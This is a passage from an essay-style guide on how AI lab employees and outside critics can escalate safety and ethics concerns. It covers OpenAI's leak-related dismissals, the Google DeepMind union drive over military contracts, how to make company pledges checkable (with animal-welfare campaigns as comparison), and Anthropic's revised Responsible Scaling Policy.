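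Wang's case also involved an executive's email. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing it. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues to OpenAI's oversight bodies, she had received access for recruiting work, asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it, and reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

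The spokeswoman also said the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. A developer investigating a leak has good reason to worry if it can't inspect messages between its staff and a suspect. But Korbak said people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages a basic security practice. If many people at a company use an unapproved app, managers can choose whose use to punish. Without seeing OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext.

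In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi notes that, by Aschenbrenner's account, the company told him exactly which action had led to his dismissal, and that this made OpenAI look worse. That could be why the company gave fewer details in 2026, though it may also have had ordinary legal reasons.

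Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee can raise a concern the company welcomes and still lose their job over how they discussed it with an outsider. SB 53 might protect a safety researcher who warned managers about a catastrophic risk, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to a conversation with a nonprofit about the same risk.

Korbak and colleagues published their letter to OpenAI on 8 October, a day after a research leader at the company had answered it in a memo to staff. They asked the company to keep its commitment to host outside safety auditors, preserve monitorability, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, though thezvi points out that it would probably have said so whether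 or not it meant it.

The request for clear rules is the easiest to check, though the letter set no date for them. Korbak later said that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but people with those fears have little reason to voice them publicly.

On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly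 replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. If that is accurate, the employees raised their concern privately while there was still time to act, but without success.

### Precautions at each step

Before sending even a private note, an employee should find out what their contract, share agreement and visa allow. They need their own employment lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. Their lawyer can also tell them whether they need to report to an authority before going public. Such a report is much easier to arrange at the start than after a post has gone up.

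Employees should show documents to a lawyer before anyone else outside the company. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or safety groups, or disclosures about lawful conduct. Even with a lawyer, it is best to describe the documents first and ask whether it is safe to copy them.

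An employee should send **the private note** through the company's official reporting channel, or repeat it there soon afterwards, because a chat with a friendly manager may not start any legal time limit. The note should say that it raises a safety concern and name the law or policy involved. The employee can keep a dated record of whom they told and what answer they received, in their own words and without confidential details. They shouldn't forward company emails to a personal account to preserve evidence, because that may itself breach company policy.

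Anyone who wants to discuss the concern with an outside expert should first get written permission from someone with authority to give it:

> I'd like to discuss our monitoring proposal with Dana at the evaluation group until 30 November. I'll use the shared company channel and leave out model architectures and unreleased results. Please confirm in writing that this is allowed, or tell me what I need to change.

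This request specifies the person, the subject, the channel, the end date and what the employee will leave out. Balesni and Korbak both say they had permission for their outside work, but OpenAI still objected to how they communicated. General approval to work with an organisation may not cover Signal messages with one of its contractors. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could show the employee shared nothing confidential.

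**The formal letter** should go to the board or the committee named in the company's policy, after the lawyer has checked it for confidential material the recipients shouldn't see. If the law requires a report to a regulator before publication, the employee should file that report at this point. Outside critics working with an employee should not set the employee's deadline, because eight weeks may be too short for the employee to keep their protection.

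**A public post** should rely on facts that anyone can check. The employee should decide beforehand what to do if the company demands that they delete it, as Microsoft did with Shane Jones. Former employees should reread their exit agreement to see whether criticism could affect their shares. Someone on a visa may want a firm offer from another sponsor before publishing.

**Signing a joint letter** is somewhat safer than acting alone, but signatories are still bound by their confidentiality duties. US labour law may protect employees who act together over working conditions, though it generally excludes managers and may not cover a complaint about a model's effects on the public. Staff who organise through a union, as some at Google DeepMind have tried to do, may have a stronger position.

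If the company opens an investigation at any step, the employee can ask for the allegation in writing and for time to consult a lawyer before answering questions or unlocking a personal phone. The company may treat a refusal as grounds for dismissal, but unlocking the phone may reveal the names of colleagues who spoke in confidence. It is safer for the employee to turn off automatic deletion and keep every message, since deleting evidence during an investigation can look like guilt and may be illegal.

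## A ladder followed through: Google DeepMind staff and military contracts

Since 2024, staff at Google DeepMind have pressed Google to stop supplying AI to armed forces. They started with an internal letter and have gone as far as asking a British tribunal for a vote on union recognition. Most of the moves were more public or more damaging to the company than the one before, though nobody seems to have planned the whole sequence.

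| Move | Trigger | Time since the row above | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2024: internal letter, about 200 signatures | Reports about Google's military contracts | | End military users' access and add oversight | Google kept the contracts |
| August 2024: press report on the letter | Someone let a magazine see a copy | 3 months | No new request | Google said its contract with Israel wasn't for military use |
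| February 2025: Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Google's own revision of its AI principles | 6 months | None | Staff began the union drive |
| April 2026: joint letter, about 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Leak of a likely deal with the Pentagon | 14 months | Turn the deal down | Google signed it |
| 5 May 2026: request for union recognition | The Pentagon deal | About a week | Recognise two unions within 10 working days | Google refused on 19 May and offered talks |
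| 12 November 2026: application to the tribunal | Talks that staff thought Google wasn't taking seriously | 6 months | A ballot on recognition | No ballot date by 1 December |

### The letter and the lost pledge

About 5 per cent of Google DeepMind's workforce signed the 2024 letter, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. They objected that Google's cloud business was selling AI to armed forces. The Decoder's *Dispute over AI ethics* reports that the signatories wanted the company to cut off military users and set up new oversight.

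The signatories could point to a written pledge Google made in 2018, after a dispute over a Pentagon project called Maven, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. They also left managers room to agree, writing "We believe leadership shares our concerns," as quoted by TipRanks.

After three months, TIME obtained a copy and published the story. Google said Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel, wasn't for military use. Staff found this too vague, and it didn't address Google's contracts in the United States. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), an anonymous DeepMind employee describes two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, that leaders ignored. The communications team gave "non-answers" to questions at staff meetings.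 Open protest was risky, since Google had dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after demonstrations against Nimbus.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its website. Staff could no longer accuse the company of breaking its current rules and had to argue that the work was wrong in itself, which is harder to prove in a letter. A critic who relies on a published policy should raise the objection while the policy is still in force.

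### The Pentagon agreement

By early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms, and Google followed in late April, allowing the use of its Gemini models on classified networks.

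Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had opposed the deal inside the company. "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this," he wrote on X when the news came out. He complained that Google had accepted that it "can't veto usage" and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request.

Turner tried private persuasion first and published when it failed. Starting privately made sense because an employee may be able to reach the people negotiating a contract. But a post published after the contract is signed can only affect later ones. He might have achieved more by publishing a month earlier, though he would probably have had to reveal confidential negotiations and might have lost his job.

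The leak gave other staff a brief chance to object in public. Nearly 600 people across Google signed a letter opposing the deal, later rising to about 1,000. Only DeepMind staff had signed in 2024, so we can't conclude from the two totals that support grew fivefold. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues didn't know the letter existed, because Google had told staff nothing clear about the contract.

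Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) quotes Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider as saying the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" providing AI to support national security. She said Google remained committed to the consensus against "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight".

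The contract contains similar wording. According to Nolan, it states that Google's technology "should not be used for" these purposes, but experts said this doesn't oblige the Pentagon to comply. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thought Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that prevented a lawful use. Turner or other staff may have helped get the wording into the contract. If so, their private efforts had a small effect that outsiders can't see.

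### The union drive

According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind had already voted in April to seek recognition, after reports that the deal was close. An employer that recognises a union agrees to negotiate with it as the representative of staff. On 5 May the CWU released a letter asking management to recognise it and another union, Unite. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google had 10 working days to recognise the unions or accept mediated talks before they started a legal process.

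DeepMind responded to the deadline on 19 May, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). That was the tenth working day counting from 5 May. The company told AFP that it had declined the request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but had offered to meet through Acas, a public conciliation service (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

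The workers had organised because they wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Pay and holidays were not their reasons. DeepMind described the legal request accurately but didn't address any of the workers' four demands in its public answer.

British law gives the workers much less than they want. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that decides recognition cases, explains in *Statutory Recognition* that a union can win the legal right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could also agree to discuss military contracts, but the recognition procedure can't force it to. DeepMind now makes a similar argument about the limits of bargaining, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article based on interviews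 with union supporters.

A recognised union could still help, because staff would have a permanent organisation and union officials whom Google can't fire. It might also make a "research strike" more credible. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes such a strike as staff declining work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini. But the workers had been open about their larger aims, so Google had reason to expect more pressure over military contracts if it recognised the unions. In the bargaining model, that makes agreement less attractive to Google.

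The offer of talks opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Without an extension it would have ended in mid-June, but the unions didn't apply to the CAC until 12 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report, John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind's spokesman Tom Hewett told it that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

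If the meetings were as empty as Chadfield says, the unions waited a long time to act. But they had a reason to be careful, because once the CAC accepts an application, it won't accept another from the same union for substantially the same group of workers for three years. Some of the delay may have been useful for recruiting enough support before applying.

The rules had recently become easier for unions. Since 6 April, unions have no longer had to show that most workers are likely to support recognition, and they need only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Steinhorn puts the number of staff affected at 1,200. If half of them vote, 301 votes would be enough. Under the old rule, which also required support from 40 per cent of the workers, the unions would have needed 480.

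Steinhorn's article of 1 December describes the ballot as still to come and gives no date. The organisers hope that more than half the staff will take part. The result is hard to predict from the earlier vote, in which 98 per cent supported seeking recognition, because only CWU members took part. The CAC can recognise a union without a ballot if more than half the workers belong to it, so the expected ballot suggests that fewer than half have joined.

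Support among active members can be a poor guide to how other staff will vote. In November 2026, UK staff of the games company Rockstar rejected recognition of a different union by 75.3 to 24.7 per cent, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). That dispute was not about military work, but the result shows the risk of asking for a formal count. If DeepMind's staff vote no, Google can say that the objectors are a minority.

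### Why protest worked better in 2018

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google defended the work at first, then decided not to renew the contract. The staff protest probably influenced that decision, although Google may have had other reasons. The project continued without Google, and Computer Weekly mentions reports that the US has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

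Staff used some of the same methods in 2026, but Google kept the contract. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers' position. Managers have less reason to fear resignations if they can replace people easily or want fewer of them. This may be true of Google as a whole, but it fits DeepMind less well. Steinhorn's interviewees said that DeepMind's researchers are scarce, that the company worries a lot about losing them, and that it has laid no one off for years. The interviewees have an interest in believing this, but if they are right, a weak labour market can't explain much of DeepMind's refusal.

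Laura Nolan also says that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. That would make it harder to collect signatures and helps explain why some staff hadn't heard of the joint letter, but not why Google was unmoved by the hundreds who signed.

Since 30 October, British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit members (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Google has agreed to admit the union Prospect to its UK offices. The deal doesn't cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected (UA.News, *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*). The change in law may partly test whether restricted communication has been the main obstacle to union growth at DeepMind. If it has, membership should grow once organisers can reach everyone.

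Rivals' decisions probably mattered too. The Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). It is harder to shame a company for terms that most of its competitors have accepted, and employees who leave in protest have fewer places to go. Google and OpenAI staff had made a similar complaint in their joint letter about military AI.

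Google could have refused the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did. But the Pentagon's response to Anthropic showed that a developer that refused in 2026 risked losing sales to every defence contractor, whereas Google had given up one contract in 2018. That threat is the most convincing explanation for why Google signed, because the Pentagon had just punished a direct competitor. It can't explain why Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, about a year earlier. Google's leaders may already have wanted military work by then, in which case the later threat gave them another reason to sign.

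All these conditions changed between 2018 and 2026, so comparing the two disputes can't show which condition made the difference. The April letter's failure also doesn't prove that staff protest has stopped working at Google. Several thousand signatures might have changed the result, or the same 600 might have if they had come while the company was still deciding.

### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, also in 2026, is a closer comparison. OpenAI had publicly supported the limits Anthropic wanted on military use, then accepted a contract that critics thought fell short of them. Employees objected, and at least one senior person resigned. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and the press covered the dispute heavily. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

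OpenAI made concessions even though it faced the same weak job market as Google and had the same example of what happened to Anthropic, so neither factor rules out concessions. The clearest difference between the two companies is that Google drew less outside attention. Nolan found that Google's deal had received less scrutiny than OpenAI's, even within the company, and she reported no customer boycott of Google. The DeepMind researcher she interviewed thought management hoped people had moved on.

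This suggests that customers and the press influenced OpenAI more than its staff did. A ChatGPT subscriber can cancel in a minute, while someone who objects to Google's contract may rely on Google for email, phone software and documents. However, customers, journalists and employees all pressured OpenAI at about the same time, so outsiders can't separate their effects. OpenAI had also contradicted its own recent position, which was easy to criticise, whereas Google had removed its pledge more than a year before it signed.

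Staff may have the most influence when they help create that outside pressure. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees had never had very direct leverage, but they could point out a problem and make it too damaging for the company to continue. On that view, a joint letter that only managers read would have little influence, even with 1,000 names on it. It could do more if it gave customers or prospective researchers a specific reason to avoid Google.

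Altman also promised only to change parts of the contract, while DeepMind's staff want Google to end military use altogether. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's lacks, though he warned that other terms might undermine it. DeepMind staff could ask for the same guarantee. It would fall far short of their aim, but Google would find it harder to call the request unrealistic when a competitor appears to have obtained such a term from the same customer.

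Publicity does seem to have moved DeepMind on a smaller matter, its non-disparagement clauses. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had taken part in the union drive, resigned because she thought the company's military contracts didn't require enough human oversight of decisions to kill. She also revealed that researchers' employment contracts barred them for life from disparaging DeepMind. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend those clauses for existing staff. DeepMind can remove them without losing a customer, as OpenAI could when its exit agreements became public.

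## Checking and crediting a concession

When a developer gives in, the critic has to work out what it has agreed to do. Suppose the joint letter about the missing test report brings this answer in January:

> We've heard the concerns about our test reports, and we're committed to being more consistent in future.

Nobody could ever show that the company had broken this promise. To be checkable, a concession needs a published text, a date, a named owner who is responsible for it, and evidence of compliance that outsiders can see. The critics could draft a version that has all of these and ask the company to publish it:

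> From 1 February we will publish a test report, with biological and cyber results, on the day of every major release, including any update we announce as a new model. Our head of safety is responsible. A public page will list each release beside the date of its report. We will announce any change to this promise, with our reasons, at least 60 days before it takes effect.

The owner here is a job title, so the promise still has an owner if someone leaves, as David Robinson left OpenAI.

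A deadline is little use if nobody can check what was done by then. Restaurant Brands International (RBI), which owns Burger King and Popeyes, promised to improve the welfare of its chickens by 2024, using "outcome-based and practice-based metrics". When the deadline arrived, RBI still hadn't disclosed what it was measuring, according to a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network.

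Without published evidence, even people who follow a subject can disagree about who kept their word. Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* includes Shake Shack among the chains that have found plenty of cage-free eggs. The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of animal protection groups, lists Shake Shack among companies that missed their deadline. The Alliance based this on the fact that Shake Shack hadn't published proof of meeting its pledge, which doesn't establish that it failed to meet it.

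### Whether to praise partial progress

In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argues that punishing companies for partial progress teaches them to stop making it. He was responding to a campaign against responsible scaling policies, in which developers set out the safeguards they will need as their models become more capable. The campaign ran advertisements quoting AI leaders who had admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong.

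Johnston thought these admissions were useful because they encouraged legislators and the public to take the danger seriously. If campaigners use them to attack the companies, executives have a reason to keep quiet. Similarly, if a company faces more hostility for publishing an inadequate safety policy than for having none, its competitors will learn not to publish one.

Johnston preferred the way animal advocates had treated Popeyes. In January 2020 the chain adopted the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for chickens raised for meat, with a deadline of 2024. The campaign group Mercy For Animals publicly commended it (Von Alt, 2020, *Progress! New Popeyes Commitment Will Reduce Suffering for Chickens*). Johnston doubts that whoever wrote the press release thought Popeyes had stopped mistreating animals. The praise signaled to Popeyes and its competitors that the group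 would reward companies that moved ahead of their rivals and would pressure the rest.

One reader replied that a developer's candour may deserve criticism. If executives believe their technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 10 or 20 years, the public may fairly ask why they are building it. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but thought this campaign was meant to punish one developer for releasing a weak policy. He compared the situation to a repeated game in which a player should cooperate whenever the other side does. The reader answered that, to the campaigners, the developers were already failing to cooperate by building larger models.

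Another reader wanted both more praise and more pressure, with one organisation thanking executives for speaking openly while a more radical one attacked their hypocrisy. This reader saw almost no risk of the executives going quiet, because they would not want to lose control of the public discussion. Johnston accepted that radical groups can make moderate reforms look more acceptable, but he didn't think this worked when the radicals attacked the reform itself. In his experience of campaigning for cage-free eggs, groups that called the reform a scam had only spread the belief that it was meaningless. The reader changed their mind on this point and retracted the earlier comment.

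Nobody in the exchange had data on how companies respond to praise, but Johnston's argument fits Baron and Diermeier's point about companies that expect further demands. A critic can still use a developer's admissions, as long as the complaint is about what the developer did next. "You said in June that this model might help someone build a weapon, and you released it in July without testing for that" criticises the release, so it gives executives less reason to regret their honesty than an advertisement that mocks them for worrying.

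### How often companies keep animal welfare pledges

The Open Wing Alliance counts how many companies have kept their promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89 per cent a year earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The count covered 1,147 food companies (Ethical Marketing News, *New Report*), so about 90 had not complied.

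The figure is impressive, but it comes from the campaigners who won many of the pledges. It also gives every company equal weight, so a small café chain counts as much as a supermarket. When Betts announced the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that it would overstate progress for hens if the biggest egg buyers were less likely to comply. The reader also noted that the count includes companies that met their pledges late, and that its cut-off was in July, while the previous year's was in April. Betts said workload had caused the delay and that the rate would have risen with an April cut-off too.

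The Better Chicken Commitment has a much worse record. More than 200 companies in North America had adopted it by August 2023, when Bloomberg reported Mercy For Animals' finding that 34 brands had withdrawn or stopped reporting and more than half of the signatories were behind. The National Restaurant Association, the companies' own trade body, predicted in *Better Chicken Commitment presents unreachable goal for many restaurants* (2023) that very few of the restaurant companies would meet their deadlines. In Europe, over 380 companies have signed. Compassion in World Farming's *ChickenTrack 2024* (2025) assessed the 93 most influential and found mixed progress.

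A company can keep a cage-free egg pledge by changing what it buys, and by 2025 almost half of US laying hens were cage-free. The Better Chicken Commitment includes standards for lighting, air quality, space and breed. Farmers Weekly's *KFC faces backlash for abandoning Better Chicken Commitment* reports that most signatories had made many of the changes, but some struggled to find enough slower-growing birds. A critic of an AI developer should therefore ask whether the developer can keep its promise without waiting for suppliers or rivals. A developer can publish a test report by itself, but it may not be able to protect its models against foreign intelligence services.

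Laws may also explain part of the success with eggs. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the European Union has banned the most restrictive cages since 2012 and that ten US states have restricted caged eggs or the cages. Companies in those places would have had to change even without a campaign.

Following up on a pledge can help, as it seems to have done with Burger King. The chain reported in 2017 that it served only cage-free eggs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, then retracted the claim. Compassion in World Farming (2020) describes how the discrepancy appeared in a public tracker, Bloomberg asked Burger King's parent company, RBI, to explain it, and RBI then issued a global pledge. RBI later postponed its North American deadline from 2025 to 2030. When it published a plan with dates for the United States and Canada, Rosas (2024), writing for Mercy For Animals in *PROGRESS*,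 credited the plan and recorded the postponement in the same article. By January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance listed RBI among companies reporting good progress. This account comes from the advocates, who can't show what RBI would have done without them, but each time they had a published claim or date to hold the company to.

The 92 per cent figure doesn't include the more than 1,000 pledges that fell due in 2025. Some companies have since narrowed or postponed theirs. Unilever has reached 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7 per cent, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a news release about a protest by animal advocates. It has announced that it will end its commitment to reach 100 per cent worldwide. Sodexo has extended its deadline to 2035 in some countries. Other companies, including the dairy company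 Land O'Lakes, have quietly removed their policies, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). Such changes are another reason to archive a developer's promises.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

AI developers can withdraw promises too. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models, or delay their release, if it couldn't meet the safety requirements it had set for them. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Some of the hardest requirements became recommendations for the whole industry, although GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

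Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, so it had a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The company also thought the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible without collective action. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

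Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, puts more emphasis on flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid promise can force a company into the wrong action when circumstances change. Protecting models from state-backed thieves might have required a pause of several years, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop while others continued. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

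Critics said Anthropic's staff had encouraged that impression. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that a commitment the company can change at any time is not a commitment to pause. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

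thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on and made future agreements between developers and governments harder. He still gives it credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Habryka also thought that abandoning the old policy was right, because it was unworkable, but that Anthropic should be accountable for having made the promise.

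Criticising a withdrawal can also discourage developers from making ambitious promises. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable, the effect Johnston worried about. But if companies can drop promises without criticism, they can gain goodwill from making them without having to keep them. A critic should object to the withdrawal and give the developer some credit for advance notice and honest reasons.

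Some of what replaced the pledge is easier to check. Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone can see when one is late. It also promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress on them. One goal is to launch "moonshot" research projects in information security, and an outsider would struggle to show that the company had failed at that.

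The company also postponed pre-training of its next models in November, when the old pledge no longer applied. So a developer can still slow down without a written promise, though outsiders have less to appeal to if it presses ahead.

Critics who have a choice should prioritize a completed act over an ongoing promise. Once the September test report is public, the developer can't take back what readers have learned from it, but next year it could abandon a promise to publish future reports.

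### How to step down

If the developer has done enough, the critics should keep their assurance to hold back, and de-escalate as publicly as they escalated. In the example, they could put this at the top of their post and send it to everyone who signed the joint letter:

> On 20 January the company published the September test report, with the biological and cyber results we asked for. It has promised a report with every future major release, but has not yet said who is responsible for these reports. We thank the staff who did this work. We are closing the joint letter to new signatures and will take no further action on this request for now. On 1 July we will compare the company's releases with its reports and publish what we find. We will reopen the dispute before then if it releases a major model without a report, or withdraws or weakens its promise.

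In this statement, the critics credit the company with the published report but leave the new promise open until someone can check it. They also acknowledge to the company's staff that their work made a difference, without claiming that the letter caused the change. The critics should check these facts with the company before publishing the statement, as they did for the original post.

The critics should pause only their action on this request. A signatory who also objects to the company's military contracts can keep saying so. If the promise covers several years, the critics can repeat the review every six months and make a named person responsible for it. The review may take an hour, but volunteers move on, and a developer will soon notice if nobody does it.

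If the developer misses a report in May, one private note with a week to reply is enough for the critics to find out whether it was an oversight. They can then publish without repeating the whole ladder, because the promise and the earlier correspondence are already public.

### When every step has failed

If the developer refuses even after the joint letter, the critics can keep campaigning, as the Rainforest Action Network did for years against Mitsubishi. But after a year with no new evidence or supporters, another letter will probably achieve little.

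Stopping frees the critics to work on something else. They should publish a short final account of the request, the developer's reasons for refusing and the evidence. It should also say what would make them return, such as a new chief executive or an accident of the kind they had warned about. They shouldn't call a refusal a partial success to please their supporters, because the developer will take that as permission to do the same again.

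An employee can also resign. This makes sense if staying would mean doing work they believe is wrong, or if the company uses their presence to reassure others. But they would lose their access and their say in later decisions, so an employee who still wins smaller arguments inside the company may do more good by staying. Before signing an exit agreement, anyone who leaves should decide with a lawyer whether to explain their reasons publicly.

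Going to legislators is the best choice when the developer's main reason for refusing is that its competitors wouldn't follow. In the discussion of version 3.0, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the original theory behind such policies had depended on turning them into regulation. Chick-fil-A shows the difference a law can make. The restaurant chain doubts it will meet its 2026 cage-free pledge on time, according to Tasting Table, but says it follows state laws that require cage-free eggs, including those in California and Colorado.

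Legislation is slow, as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act shows, and the people drafting it will also hear from the developer's lobbyists. But critics who have worked through the ladder can give a legislator dated letters, the developer's replies and a specific request. If the developer's only objection was that it couldn't act alone, the critics can ask it to support a law that also binds its competitors.
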